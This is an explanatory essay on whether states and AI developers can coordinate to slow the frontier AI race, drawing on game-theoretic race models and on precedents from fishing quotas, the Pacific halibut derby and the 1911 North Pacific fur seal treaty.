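# International coordination on frontier AI safety: can the leading states restrain a race?

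## Why rivals race when both would gain from restraint

International coordination on frontier AI safety is the effort by states and companies to agree on limits to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time ("frontier AI"), or on how fast developers build them. The leading states, whose developers work at or near that frontier, are currently the United States and China. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that the heads of several American AI companies spoke in favor of a slower pace in September 2026. But their companies have kept releasing stronger models, and the usual explanation is that nobody wants to slow down alone.

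Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. Better engineering does not remove the problem. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, points out that even if AI systems are reliable, competition between developers and between nations still creates dangers.

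Rivals race partly because the benefits of safety are shared. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare safety to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Nobody can keep others from enjoying such a good, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A company that spends on safety therefore pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it is tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. Social pressure within an industry may not be enough to stop this. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude that governance below the national level falls short when the private reward for harmful conduct outweighs the disapproval it attracts. States can compel their own companies to show restraint, but each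 state is then tempted to free-ride on the others.

### Two games

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike to an outsider. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates both with nuclear weapons. Suppose that a state loses 1 by building them, and that if only one state has them, it can take 2 from its rival. In each cell below, state A's payoff comes first.

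| Prisoner's dilemma | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A does better by building (1 against 0). If B builds, A still does better by building (−1 against −2). B reasons the same way, so both build and get −1, although both would have got 0 by refraining. Promises do not help, because each state would do better by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of later retaliation.

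Now suppose both states have the weapons and must decide whether to use them. Each can retaliate after an attack, but less strongly than if it had struck first.

| Assurance game (stag hunt) | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Here a state that expects the other to refrain has no reason to strike, while a state that expects an attack does better to strike. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by departing from them alone. Which one comes about depends only on how much the states trust each other. With these numbers, a state should refrain if it puts the chance that the other will refrain above one in three.

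In an assurance game, verification (finding out whether parties keep to an agreement) can be most of what a treaty needs, because a state that sees its rival complying wants to comply too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even when its rival complies, so verification helps only if somebody acts on the results.

### The smallest coalition that pays

With more than two states, the question is how many must join. Suppose there are ten states. When one restrains itself, all ten gain 1 unit each, but that state also loses 3.

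| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

A state that restrains itself alone loses 2. Three that do so break even, and four gain 1 each even if the other six do nothing. Four is therefore the minimum coalition, the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if nobody else joins. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this idea in the 1970s. The political scientist Duncan Snidal applied it to states in 1985 to challenge the then-common view that cooperation needs a single dominant power. Blomquist and colleagues draw on a related notion from the economist Mancur Olson, the "privileged group", whose members have the means and the motive to supply a public good whatever others do. They also warn that great powers may still feed the race if they act separately,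 each for its own safety, and this warning fits AI well.

A member that gains from a coalition may still be tempted to leave it. If one of the four leaves and the other three carry on, the leaver gets 3 instead of 1. If the coalition collapses, the leaver gets 0. The remaining three would only break even by continuing, so they have no reason to do so. This makes the threat of collapse believable and holds the four together. The same threat doesn't hold a coalition of five together, because if one member leaves, the remaining four still gain 1 each and would sensibly continue, and the leaver gets 4 instead of 2.

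The economist Scott Barrett based a theory of environmental treaties on this reasoning in the 1990s. He called a treaty self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The treaty of four passes both tests. A fifth state's gain, for example, would fall from 4 units to 2 if it joined. But the ten states together gain only 28 units from this treaty, compared with 70 if all of them restrained themselves. To do better, a treaty needs a provision that makes membership worth more or staying out worth less, as the fur seal treaty signed by four states in 1911 did.

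### When one outsider can do the harm alone

All of this assumes that restraint adds up, so that four careful states out of ten bring four-tenths of the benefit, but some dangers don't work that way. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work with Seth Baum, De Neufville (2021) stresses the difference between outcomes that depend on a single actor and those that depend on contributions from many.

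The example changes if any one state can cause the whole harm. The 10 units of benefit then arrive only if all ten states restrain themselves. If only nine do, each of the nine loses 3 units and gains nothing. The minimum coalition therefore rises from four to ten. Free riding disappears, because a state that left the ten would lose its own net gain of 7 units, and the game becomes a ten-player stag hunt. But a state that doubts the danger exists, or wants the prize badly enough to accept the danger, will still go ahead, and the others' restraint will then protect no one.

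The uncontrolled release of a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task, would be a danger of this kind. The coalition must then include every state able to build one, so a coalition of two is enough as long as only two states can.

### Models of the race itself

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety each side gives up to win, which the tables leave out. Later work starts from this model. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the top score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as the disaster. When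 μ is high, winning depends more on capability than on cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. Putting numbers into all three gives these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
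| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when the technology rewards skill more than haste. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a risk is worth taking. Once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

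*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the top score always wins. A number *m* sets how decisive a lead is. A state whose net performance is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and over 99% of the time at *m* = 10. Risk generally rises with *m*, because when *m* is low, states have little reason to give up safety for a lead that may not count. Openness about capabilities has two opposite effects. States that find themselves far apart compete less, while states that find themselves level cut corners to get ahead. Except in very decisive races, the first effect is larger, so openness is safer than secrecy.

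The paper's historical example of the danger of secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles to its own 40. An inspector might have prevented the rush. But the model also implies that an inspector could do harm by showing two states in a winner-takes-all race that they are nearly level.

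Another of their results is relevant to the reckless outsider. When carelessness by the state that loses the race can also cause the disaster, both states choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution even though the other's carelessness may still cause the disaster.

In both models each side chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at every moment. Knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability passes what safety work can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it grows no less likely as the excess grows. "Pacing" here means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Write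 λ for the danger of racing, condensed into one number. The results then fall into three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two borders are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9 both firms would prefer to pace. Yet in one worked case, as in the stag hunt, a leader whose rival races regardless will also race, because slowing down would leave it about 1.5% worse off.

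When the danger is low, the firms face no dilemma, because both profit more from racing than from pacing together. Any harm from the race falls on the public, whose losses the model leaves out of the firms' profits. Secrecy brings the dilemma back when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on release. Pacing then survives only if the delay between development and release is short. If the delay is longer, each firm would cheat and secretly build a lead, although both would prefer that neither did. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

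### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

People who think an agreement is hopeless usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breakout, a sudden or secret advance meant to gain a decisive lead, is too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argued that the AI race has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A state can hold nuclear weapons in reserve and retaliate if attacked, but he thinks building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, and the loser gets no chance to respond. In his view, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

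In the essay's calculation, *W* is the value of winning, *D* is the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and *p* is the probability of that escape. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is positive only when *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. Ash's 50% threshold is right if *D* equals *W*. If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more.

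The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, a point the essay stresses. But the cost of losing affects how much trust a state needs. With *p* at 20% and *D* nine times *W*, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the figure rises to 62%. So Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind for good still matters in a stag hunt.

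The two sides may also disagree about *p*. If one government puts the risk at 5% and its rival puts it at 20%, the first faces a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt. The first will build whatever its rival does, and the second, knowing this, will build too. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may then matter as much as inspecting its data centres.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further than the essay. It argues that racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, by more than advocates of racing allow. It also argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. If so, racing is in nobody's interest, and rivals who race are making a mistake. This diagnosis is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma because people can correct mistakes,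 but it depends on estimates of risk and reward that advocates of racing reject.

Some of them reject the premise that society is going too fast. On this view, competition speeds AI up, but not much beyond the pace that would be best for everyone. Developers have reason to be careful because they would suffer a good part of any disaster themselves. Other pressures slow AI down too much. A politician who restricts AI gets the credit at home, while the whole world loses out from the delayed benefits. The essay's calculation leaves out such benefits, because in it one side's gain from winning is the other's loss. If a successful AI would cure diseases on both sides, and the risk is small, both may well prefer the race to a pause, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's low range.

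The usual explanation is that a developer weighs only the danger it adds to what its competitors are already causing, while finishing first rather than second can mean enormous profit instead of bankruptcy. Many who would never want a permanent ban would still take a year or two for testing if rivals did the same. Defenders of the present pace once argued, reasonably, that if companies wanted common limits they would be asking governments for them, and they were not. That argument has been harder to maintain since September 2026, as Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all spoken in favour of pacing. But their support doesn't clearly prove the defenders wrong, because public statements are easy to make and critics suspect established firms of seeking protection from newcomers.

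### How far ahead the United States is

On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch cybersecurity comparison for late 2026 that puts the Chinese GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article forecasts that the general gap will widen to as much as nine months as American rules on renting chips tighten and American companies make it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

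The engineer Sebastian Raschka gets a smaller number by instead comparing models that anyone can download with models that their makers keep closed. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Epoch AI puts the average lag of downloadable models since January 2026 at four months.

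Gaps in test scores can look smaller still. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4, but a few points on one test can't be converted into months. Taken together, the evidence seems to support a gap of three to seven months for published models. The gap between the companies' unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

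The US lead over China limits how long the United States can stop or slow down alone. If it stopped and China moved at the previous US pace, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If the United States slowed to half speed instead, the lead would last 14. Amodei reasons this way and wants the largest possible lead to allow time to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found no clear answer. A larger lead could also increase the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a larger lead lowers the risk when the rivalry is mild but raises it when the rivalry is bitter.

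A joint pause by the United States and China removes that limit but faces another, which is their lead over whoever is third. The two countries are enough until an outsider can build what they have agreed not to build, and how long a pause can last under that pressure is a separate strategic problem. Downloadable models shorten the lead, because any state can start from a system about three months behind the best. Improving on that system takes compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, which is far scarcer than the models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which still trails by only about half a year. A determined third country might therefore need less hardware than the American total suggests, particularly if Chinese companies kept publishing their best models until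 the pause began.

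## Fishing quotas and the race to fish

Fishing fleets have run races much like the one between AI developers, and governments have slowed some of them. The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in 1954 why boats overfish waters that are open to everyone. Suppose a lone boat would catch 19 tonnes a year, each additional boat lowers every boat's catch by one tonne, and running a boat costs as much as 4 tonnes of fish are worth.

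| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Profit per boat | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 96 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 | 11 | 99 | 7 | 63 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The fleet as a whole does best with eight boats. A ninth would reduce the catch of each of the other eight by a tonne, but its owner doesn't bear that loss and would still earn 7. Boats keep joining until there are 16, which together catch a third less than the eight did and earn nothing.

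The biologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument in 1968 about herders on a shared pasture and called it the "tragedy of the commons". Each herder gets the full value of an extra animal, while all share the damage to the grass. Hardin thought the remedy was private property or rules backed by coercion.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users often work out rules for themselves. One of her examples was Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had been quarrelling, sometimes violently, over the best places for their nets. Their cooperative listed the places, and each September the fishers drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one place east every day until January, and one place west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the good places. Cheating was hard because whoever had the right to a good place that day would be there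 to see it.

Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that had lasted. In these arrangements, it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and the users had a say in changing them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and disputes were cheap to settle. Governments respected the users' right to organise, and large systems were built up from smaller ones. Ostrom also described failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, where small boats competed with trawlers and charter boats.

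### Why a total limit makes boats race

Many governments instead set a limit on the total catch and close the season when the fleet reaches it. This can protect the fish, but it gives crews a new reason to hurry. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 100 tonnes and each lands one tonne a day. The season lasts ten days and each boat catches 10 tonnes. Now suppose a boat can double its daily catch by buying a new engine that costs as much as 3 tonnes of fish. The table shows how much one boat has left after paying for any new engine.

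| | Other nine keep old engines | Other nine buy new engines |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared limit, old engine** | 10 | 5.3 |
| **Shared limit, new engine** | 15.2 | 7 |
| **Own share of 10 tonnes, old engine** | 10 | 10 |
| **Own share of 10 tonnes, new engine** | 7 | 7 |

Under the shared limit, each owner does better by buying the engine, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. All ten owners buy it, the season shrinks to five days, and each ends up with 7 instead of 10. If each boat has its own quota of 10 tonnes, the engine is a waste of money.

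The race also makes bad weather more dangerous. A boat that stays in port for one stormy day loses 0.9 tonnes in the ten-day season and 1.8 tonnes in the five-day season. If it has its own share of the quota, it loses nothing, because it can catch that share after the storm.

American regulators tried to slow such races by limiting boats' length, horsepower, gear and crew. Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan describe in *A Safer Catch?* how owners responded by spending more on whatever the rules did not limit. Crews overloaded their boats, worked around the clock and put off repairs until the season closed.

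### The halibut derby

In 1975 the season for Pacific halibut lasted about 125 days. By 1980 a larger fleet of more powerful boats had cut it to about 25 days, and by the late 1980s thousands of boats were competing in "derbies" of two or three days. Crews lost gear on the crowded grounds. Because so much fish arrived at once, processors had to freeze most of it, and fishers got a lower price.

Agreeing on a remedy took nearly two decades. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016), the Seattle fleet wanted to limit entry and most of the Alaskan fleet did not. Seattle's boats had caught more in the past, so the Alaskans expected those boats to receive much of the quota. The council, which helps regulate fishing in federal waters off Alaska, chose individual quotas in 1991, and they took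 effect in 1995.

Americans call such systems catch shares. Each holder owns a percentage of an area's annual catch limit and may land that amount at any time in the season. Holders can sell their shares, but the council caps how much anyone may own.

The derby ended at once. The council's index of season length, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged 0.01 in the three years before the quotas. It rose to 0.72 in the first year and stayed above 0.67 through 2014. NOAA Fisheries (2024), the federal fisheries agency, reports that the 2024 season ran from 15 March to 7 December. The fleet had exceeded its limit by about 2% before the quotas, but it stayed below the limit every year from 1995 to 2015. Fishers could also sell more of their halibut fresh. In 2014 they earned slightly more than before the quotas from a third as much fish, though other factors may have helped raise the price.

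The quotas do not seem to have made halibut more plentiful. Regulators cut the total catch limit from 59 million pounds in 2003 to 16 million in 2014, and biologists have found no direct link between the quotas and the size of the stock. Dividing the catch into quotas does not ensure that regulators set the total limit at the right level.

### Evidence from other fisheries

Halibut had an unusually extreme race, so its recovery may be unusual too. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) compared changes in the timing of the catch in 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares. They paired each with a similar fishery that did not adopt them at the same time, to account for other influences on the season. On average, fishers with catch shares took about one extra month to land 80% of the year's catch, a much smaller change than in halibut.

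In a handful of cases, the catch became more concentrated in time. Birkenbach notes in *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”* that these cases tended to involve cheaper fish in places where boats catch several species. Crews may have caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for valuable ones.

*The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (Pfeiffer and Gratz, 2016) estimates how likely boats fishing for sablefish off the West Coast were to start a trip on a very windy day, before and after the fishery adopted catch shares in 2001. The rate fell by 79%. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) reports that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard also fell, by 87%.

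Pfeiffer later repeated the analysis with Petesch and Vasan in eight fisheries, using comparison fisheries where they could find them. They estimated a smaller effect for sablefish, about 40%, and the other results varied widely.

| Fishery | Days open before shares | Days open after | Rate of trips in high wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | 214 | 40% lower |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 | 229 | roughly halved |
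| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 | 93 | no clear change |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper | 99 | 365 | about a third lower, together with grouper and tilefish |
| Gulf of Mexico grouper and tilefish | 365 | 365 | about a third lower, together with red snapper |
| Atlantic scallops (smaller boats) | 365 | 365 | 24% lower |
| West Coast Pacific whiting | 161 | 199 | no clear change |
| West Coast groundfish | 365 | 365 | over 50% higher |

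The groundfish boats had never had a derby, because two-month catch limits already spread their fishing over the year. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that these limits had kept boats at sea for more days than made economic sense. Owners may also have wanted to finish with groundfish sooner so they could join the crab, shrimp and salmon fisheries, where nobody had a secure share. That would have added to the race in those fisheries.

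The scallop fishery comes closest to testing a total limit without shares. Anyone could fish there until 2008. For the next two years, a smaller group of boats worked under a common quarterly limit, and in 2010 each boat received its own share. From the boats' choices, Pfeiffer and colleagues worked out how much revenue fishers had to expect from a trip before going out in high wind. The figure was about $2,300 under open access, $1,500 under the common limits and $6,000 with shares. The common limits made fishers more willing to take risks, as the theory predicts, but only slightly. The rate of trips in high wind did not rise during the two years of common limits, perhaps because so many boats had left.

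### Who received the shares

The council gave the halibut shares for free to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed fish between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to their landings in their best five years since 1984. Crew members without boats got nothing, and later entrants have generally had to buy their way in. Many of the first shares were too small to be worth a trip, so owners sold them or pooled them on fewer boats. In *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski count 73% fewer halibut boats in 2014 than at the start of the program. They conclude that younger people and some communities lost out.

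Quotas do not always widen the gap between owners and workers. *The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* reports that payments to the two groups became less unequal after quotas were introduced, although average daily pay fell slightly.

By ignoring catches after 1990, the council also made sure that nobody could earn a bigger share by fishing harder while it worked out the details. An AI agreement would face the same problem if governments announced that shares would depend on the compute each party had on the day of signing, because everyone would have a reason to build faster until then.

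### Shares of compute

Suppose governments capped the total compute for training AI each year and let developers use it first come, first served. If developers behaved like halibut boats, each would start its biggest training runs as early as possible, even if it had not finished its safety tests. No government has tried such a cap, so this is an inference from fishing. A ceiling on the size of each run would not cause the same rush, because one developer's run would not use up another's allowance. But developers could still do any number of runs below the ceiling.

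Assigned shares would limit the total without the rush, and several people have proposed them for AI. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, wants a regulator to cap the compute for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For example, a run of 100 units might require 80 permits from a careful developer and 150 from a careless one. This would make the cap somewhat elastic, because if every developer needed only 80, the same permits would cover 25% more compute than at one permit per unit. Christoph acknowledges that developers might also split up runs to stay below the threshold. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for running AI rather than training it, mainly to reward efficiency.

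The most ambitious version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries let their production of compute and robots grow at most fourfold a year. Each country has its own cap, and companies buy tradable permits at auction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that companies would find auctioned permits harder to evade than a tax, because they would have to pay before they build. Auctions would also avoid giving established companies permits for free, though the richest companies could still buy the most.

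Dividing a cap between countries is harder. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* finds no obvious split for robots, where China is ahead. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. With compute, the two countries' interests would be reversed. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, as 80,000 Hours estimates, it would get 94% of their joint total in a split by current holdings and about 20% in a split by population. Seattle and Alaska had a similar dispute, but the council could settle it.

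A national government could impose compute shares on its own companies in the same way. No such authority exists above the United States and China, and none existed above the states that signed fishing and sealing treaties. The small number of companies at the frontier may make Ostrom's kind of self-government easier, but a company planning to slow down can't see a rival's secret training run as easily as a fisher in Alanya could see a boat in the wrong place.

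Even with a government in charge, compute shares may not slow a race as halibut shares did. Fishermen were racing for fish, and a halibut share assures its owner of getting some. A compute share secures only something developers use in the race, so in that respect it is more like the old limits on horsepower. If the first company to build a superintelligence takes most of the profit or power, each company will still hurry to get more out of its share by improving its algorithms or cutting back on tests. The shares would help more if several companies could prosper, because a company that finished second would not lose everything.

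The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish their algorithms, so that a discovery no longer gives anyone a lead. According to the review, the idea has merit, but governments probably could not suppress secret projects, which could use everyone else's published work.

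## Treaties among fishing and sealing states

The council that ended the halibut derby could impose quotas because the boats fished under American law. Outside national waters nobody has that power, so states can limit hunting and fishing there only by agreeing to limit themselves. Four states did so in 1911 to save the fur seals of the North Pacific. In 2018 nine states and the European Union agreed to keep fishing fleets out of the central Arctic Ocean. On other parts of the high seas, shipowners have escaped the rules by registering their ships in countries that never accepted those rules.

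### The race for fur seals

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore in summer to breed. Most breed on the Pribilof Islands in Alaska, and in 1911 smaller herds bred on Russian and Japanese islands. *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, published by the American ocean agency NOAA, reports that the naturalist Henry Elliott estimated the Pribilof herd at about four million in 1872. By about 1911 some 200,000 were left. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could spare. Hunters at sea also shot females, and when a female was killed, the pup she was feeding on shore and the one she was carrying died too.

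The United States owned the Pribilof Islands but not the sea around them. It seized Canadian sealing ships there anyway, which led to a dispute with Britain, then in charge of Canada's foreign policy. The two governments went to arbitration, and in 1893 a tribunal in Paris decided that the United States had no authority over foreign sealers on the high seas. The tribunal also restricted hunting at certain times of year and within 60 miles of the islands, but only for British and American ships. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* (2024) counts the arbitration as a failure for the seals.

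*The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, an editorial in a 1911 law journal, describes the attempts that followed.

| Date | Proposal | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| After 1893 | Japan and Russia accept the Paris rules if similar rules protect their own herds | Britain refused, because Canadian sealers wanted to hunt those herds |
| 1897 | The United States, Japan and Russia ban sealing at sea for a year if Britain joins | Britain stayed out |
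| 1898 | Britain gives up hunting the American herd for a share in it and, reportedly, at least $500,000 | The talks collapsed over the Alaskan border |
| 1903 | The United States offers similar terms | Britain declined |

This is the American side of the story. One of the journal's editors, Chandler Anderson, had signed the eventual treaty for the United States.

Japanese ships began hunting the American herd in 1901, and soon 30 to 50 of them were working in the Bering Sea each year. The Paris rules did not apply to them, so they had an advantage over the Canadians. In 1897 the United States had forbidden its own citizens to hunt seals at sea, but this did not stop anyone else. From 1901 on, a deal with Britain alone would have been useless too.

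Britain eventually accepted that sealing at sea was destroying the herd, but it wanted compensation for the Canadian sealers. The United States refused to pay them for giving up a business that it said no longer made money, and instead offered an advance on a share of future skins. Britain agreed in February 1911, on condition that Japan and Russia also joined a ban of at least 15 years. All four states signed the treaty in Washington that July.

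### Why the 1911 treaty held

Under *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911), the four states banned sealing at sea across the North Pacific, except by indigenous people hunting from canoes in the traditional way. Any member's navy could seize an offending ship outside the others' territorial waters, but only the ship's own country could put the crew on trial. Members also closed their ports to the trade and refused to import skins from these herds unless the country that owned the breeding grounds had marked them as legal. They shared the skins taken on land as follows:

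| Herd | United States | Russia | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70% | – | 15% | 15% |
| Russian | – | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Japanese | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The shares for Canada and Japan were side payments, which compensate a party that would otherwise lose by agreeing. But the United States wanted to be free to stop the killing while the herd recovered, and a 15% share would then have paid nothing. It therefore advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each, to be repaid from their later shares of skins. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in a year without a commercial harvest, unless the herd fell below 100,000. In 1912, Congress stopped the harvest for five years.

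Canada and Japan now had a reason to want more seals. The Pribilof harvest averaged 71,500 males a year in 1940–56, and a 15% share would have been about 10,700 skins a year.

Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* devotes a chapter to this agreement. According to the bookseller Wildy's summary, the book's main lesson is that a treaty has to change states' incentives as well as set rules for them. Barrett's lecture slides, *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, list five reasons for the treaty's success: it banned sealing at sea, redistributed the catch, enforced participation, enforced compliance and deterred newcomers.

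*International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, uses Barrett's theory to explain how these parts worked together. The ban gave each herd, previously open to everyone, a single owner with good reason to look after it. The side payments left all four states better off than they would have been with unrestricted hunting. If one of them cheated, the others could let the treaty collapse, and then everyone would lose. The chapter describes a clause that allowed any member to end the treaty nine months after an unresolved violation, but that clause is not in the 1911 text and probably comes from a successor treaty of 1957. The original ran for 15 years, after which any member could end it for all four with a year's notice.

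The remaining danger was that a fifth country's ships could hunt the growing herd. The import ban didn't make that impossible, but it kept their skins out of the four treaty countries. One of these was Britain, and the treaty used London prices to value sealskins.

Side payments alone would probably not have been enough. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that they add little to what a self-enforcing treaty can achieve, because someone then has to enforce the payments. In this case the recipients, Canada and Japan, could do that themselves by sending their ships back to sea if the skins stopped coming. Barrett also explains that trade sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each country wants to be a member once enough others are.

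According to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961), the herd grew from about 200,000 to 1.5 million in roughly 40 years, which works out to about 5% a year. The treaty probably caused much of this growth, although the five-year halt to sealing on land must have helped. Japan ended the treaty in 1941. The United States and Canada then protected the eastern Pacific seals under a provisional agreement, until all four countries made a new treaty in 1957.

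Success on this scale was unusual. FAO quotes a 1984 judgement that, apart from this treaty, the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970 may have made no significant difference to the world's fisheries and wildlife.

The treaty could not guarantee good management on land either. *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981* (Roppel, 1984) describes how the United States killed over 300,000 females between 1956 and 1968, expecting that if fewer pups were born, more would survive and the yearly harvest would grow. Instead, the harvest of males fell to an average of about 27,000 a year in 1972–81. Biologists suspected several causes, including foreign fleets taking the seals' food, but had proved none. The United States ended the commercial harvest in 1984, and NOAA Fisheries' *Northern Fur Seal* still lists the Pribilof stock as depleted.

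### A fishing ban before the first catch

The sealing states agreed only after losing most of the seals, but governments acted in the central Arctic Ocean before anyone had started to fish there. The area is about 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas, surrounded by the waters of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States. Ice used to cover it all year, but some of it is now open water for part of the year.

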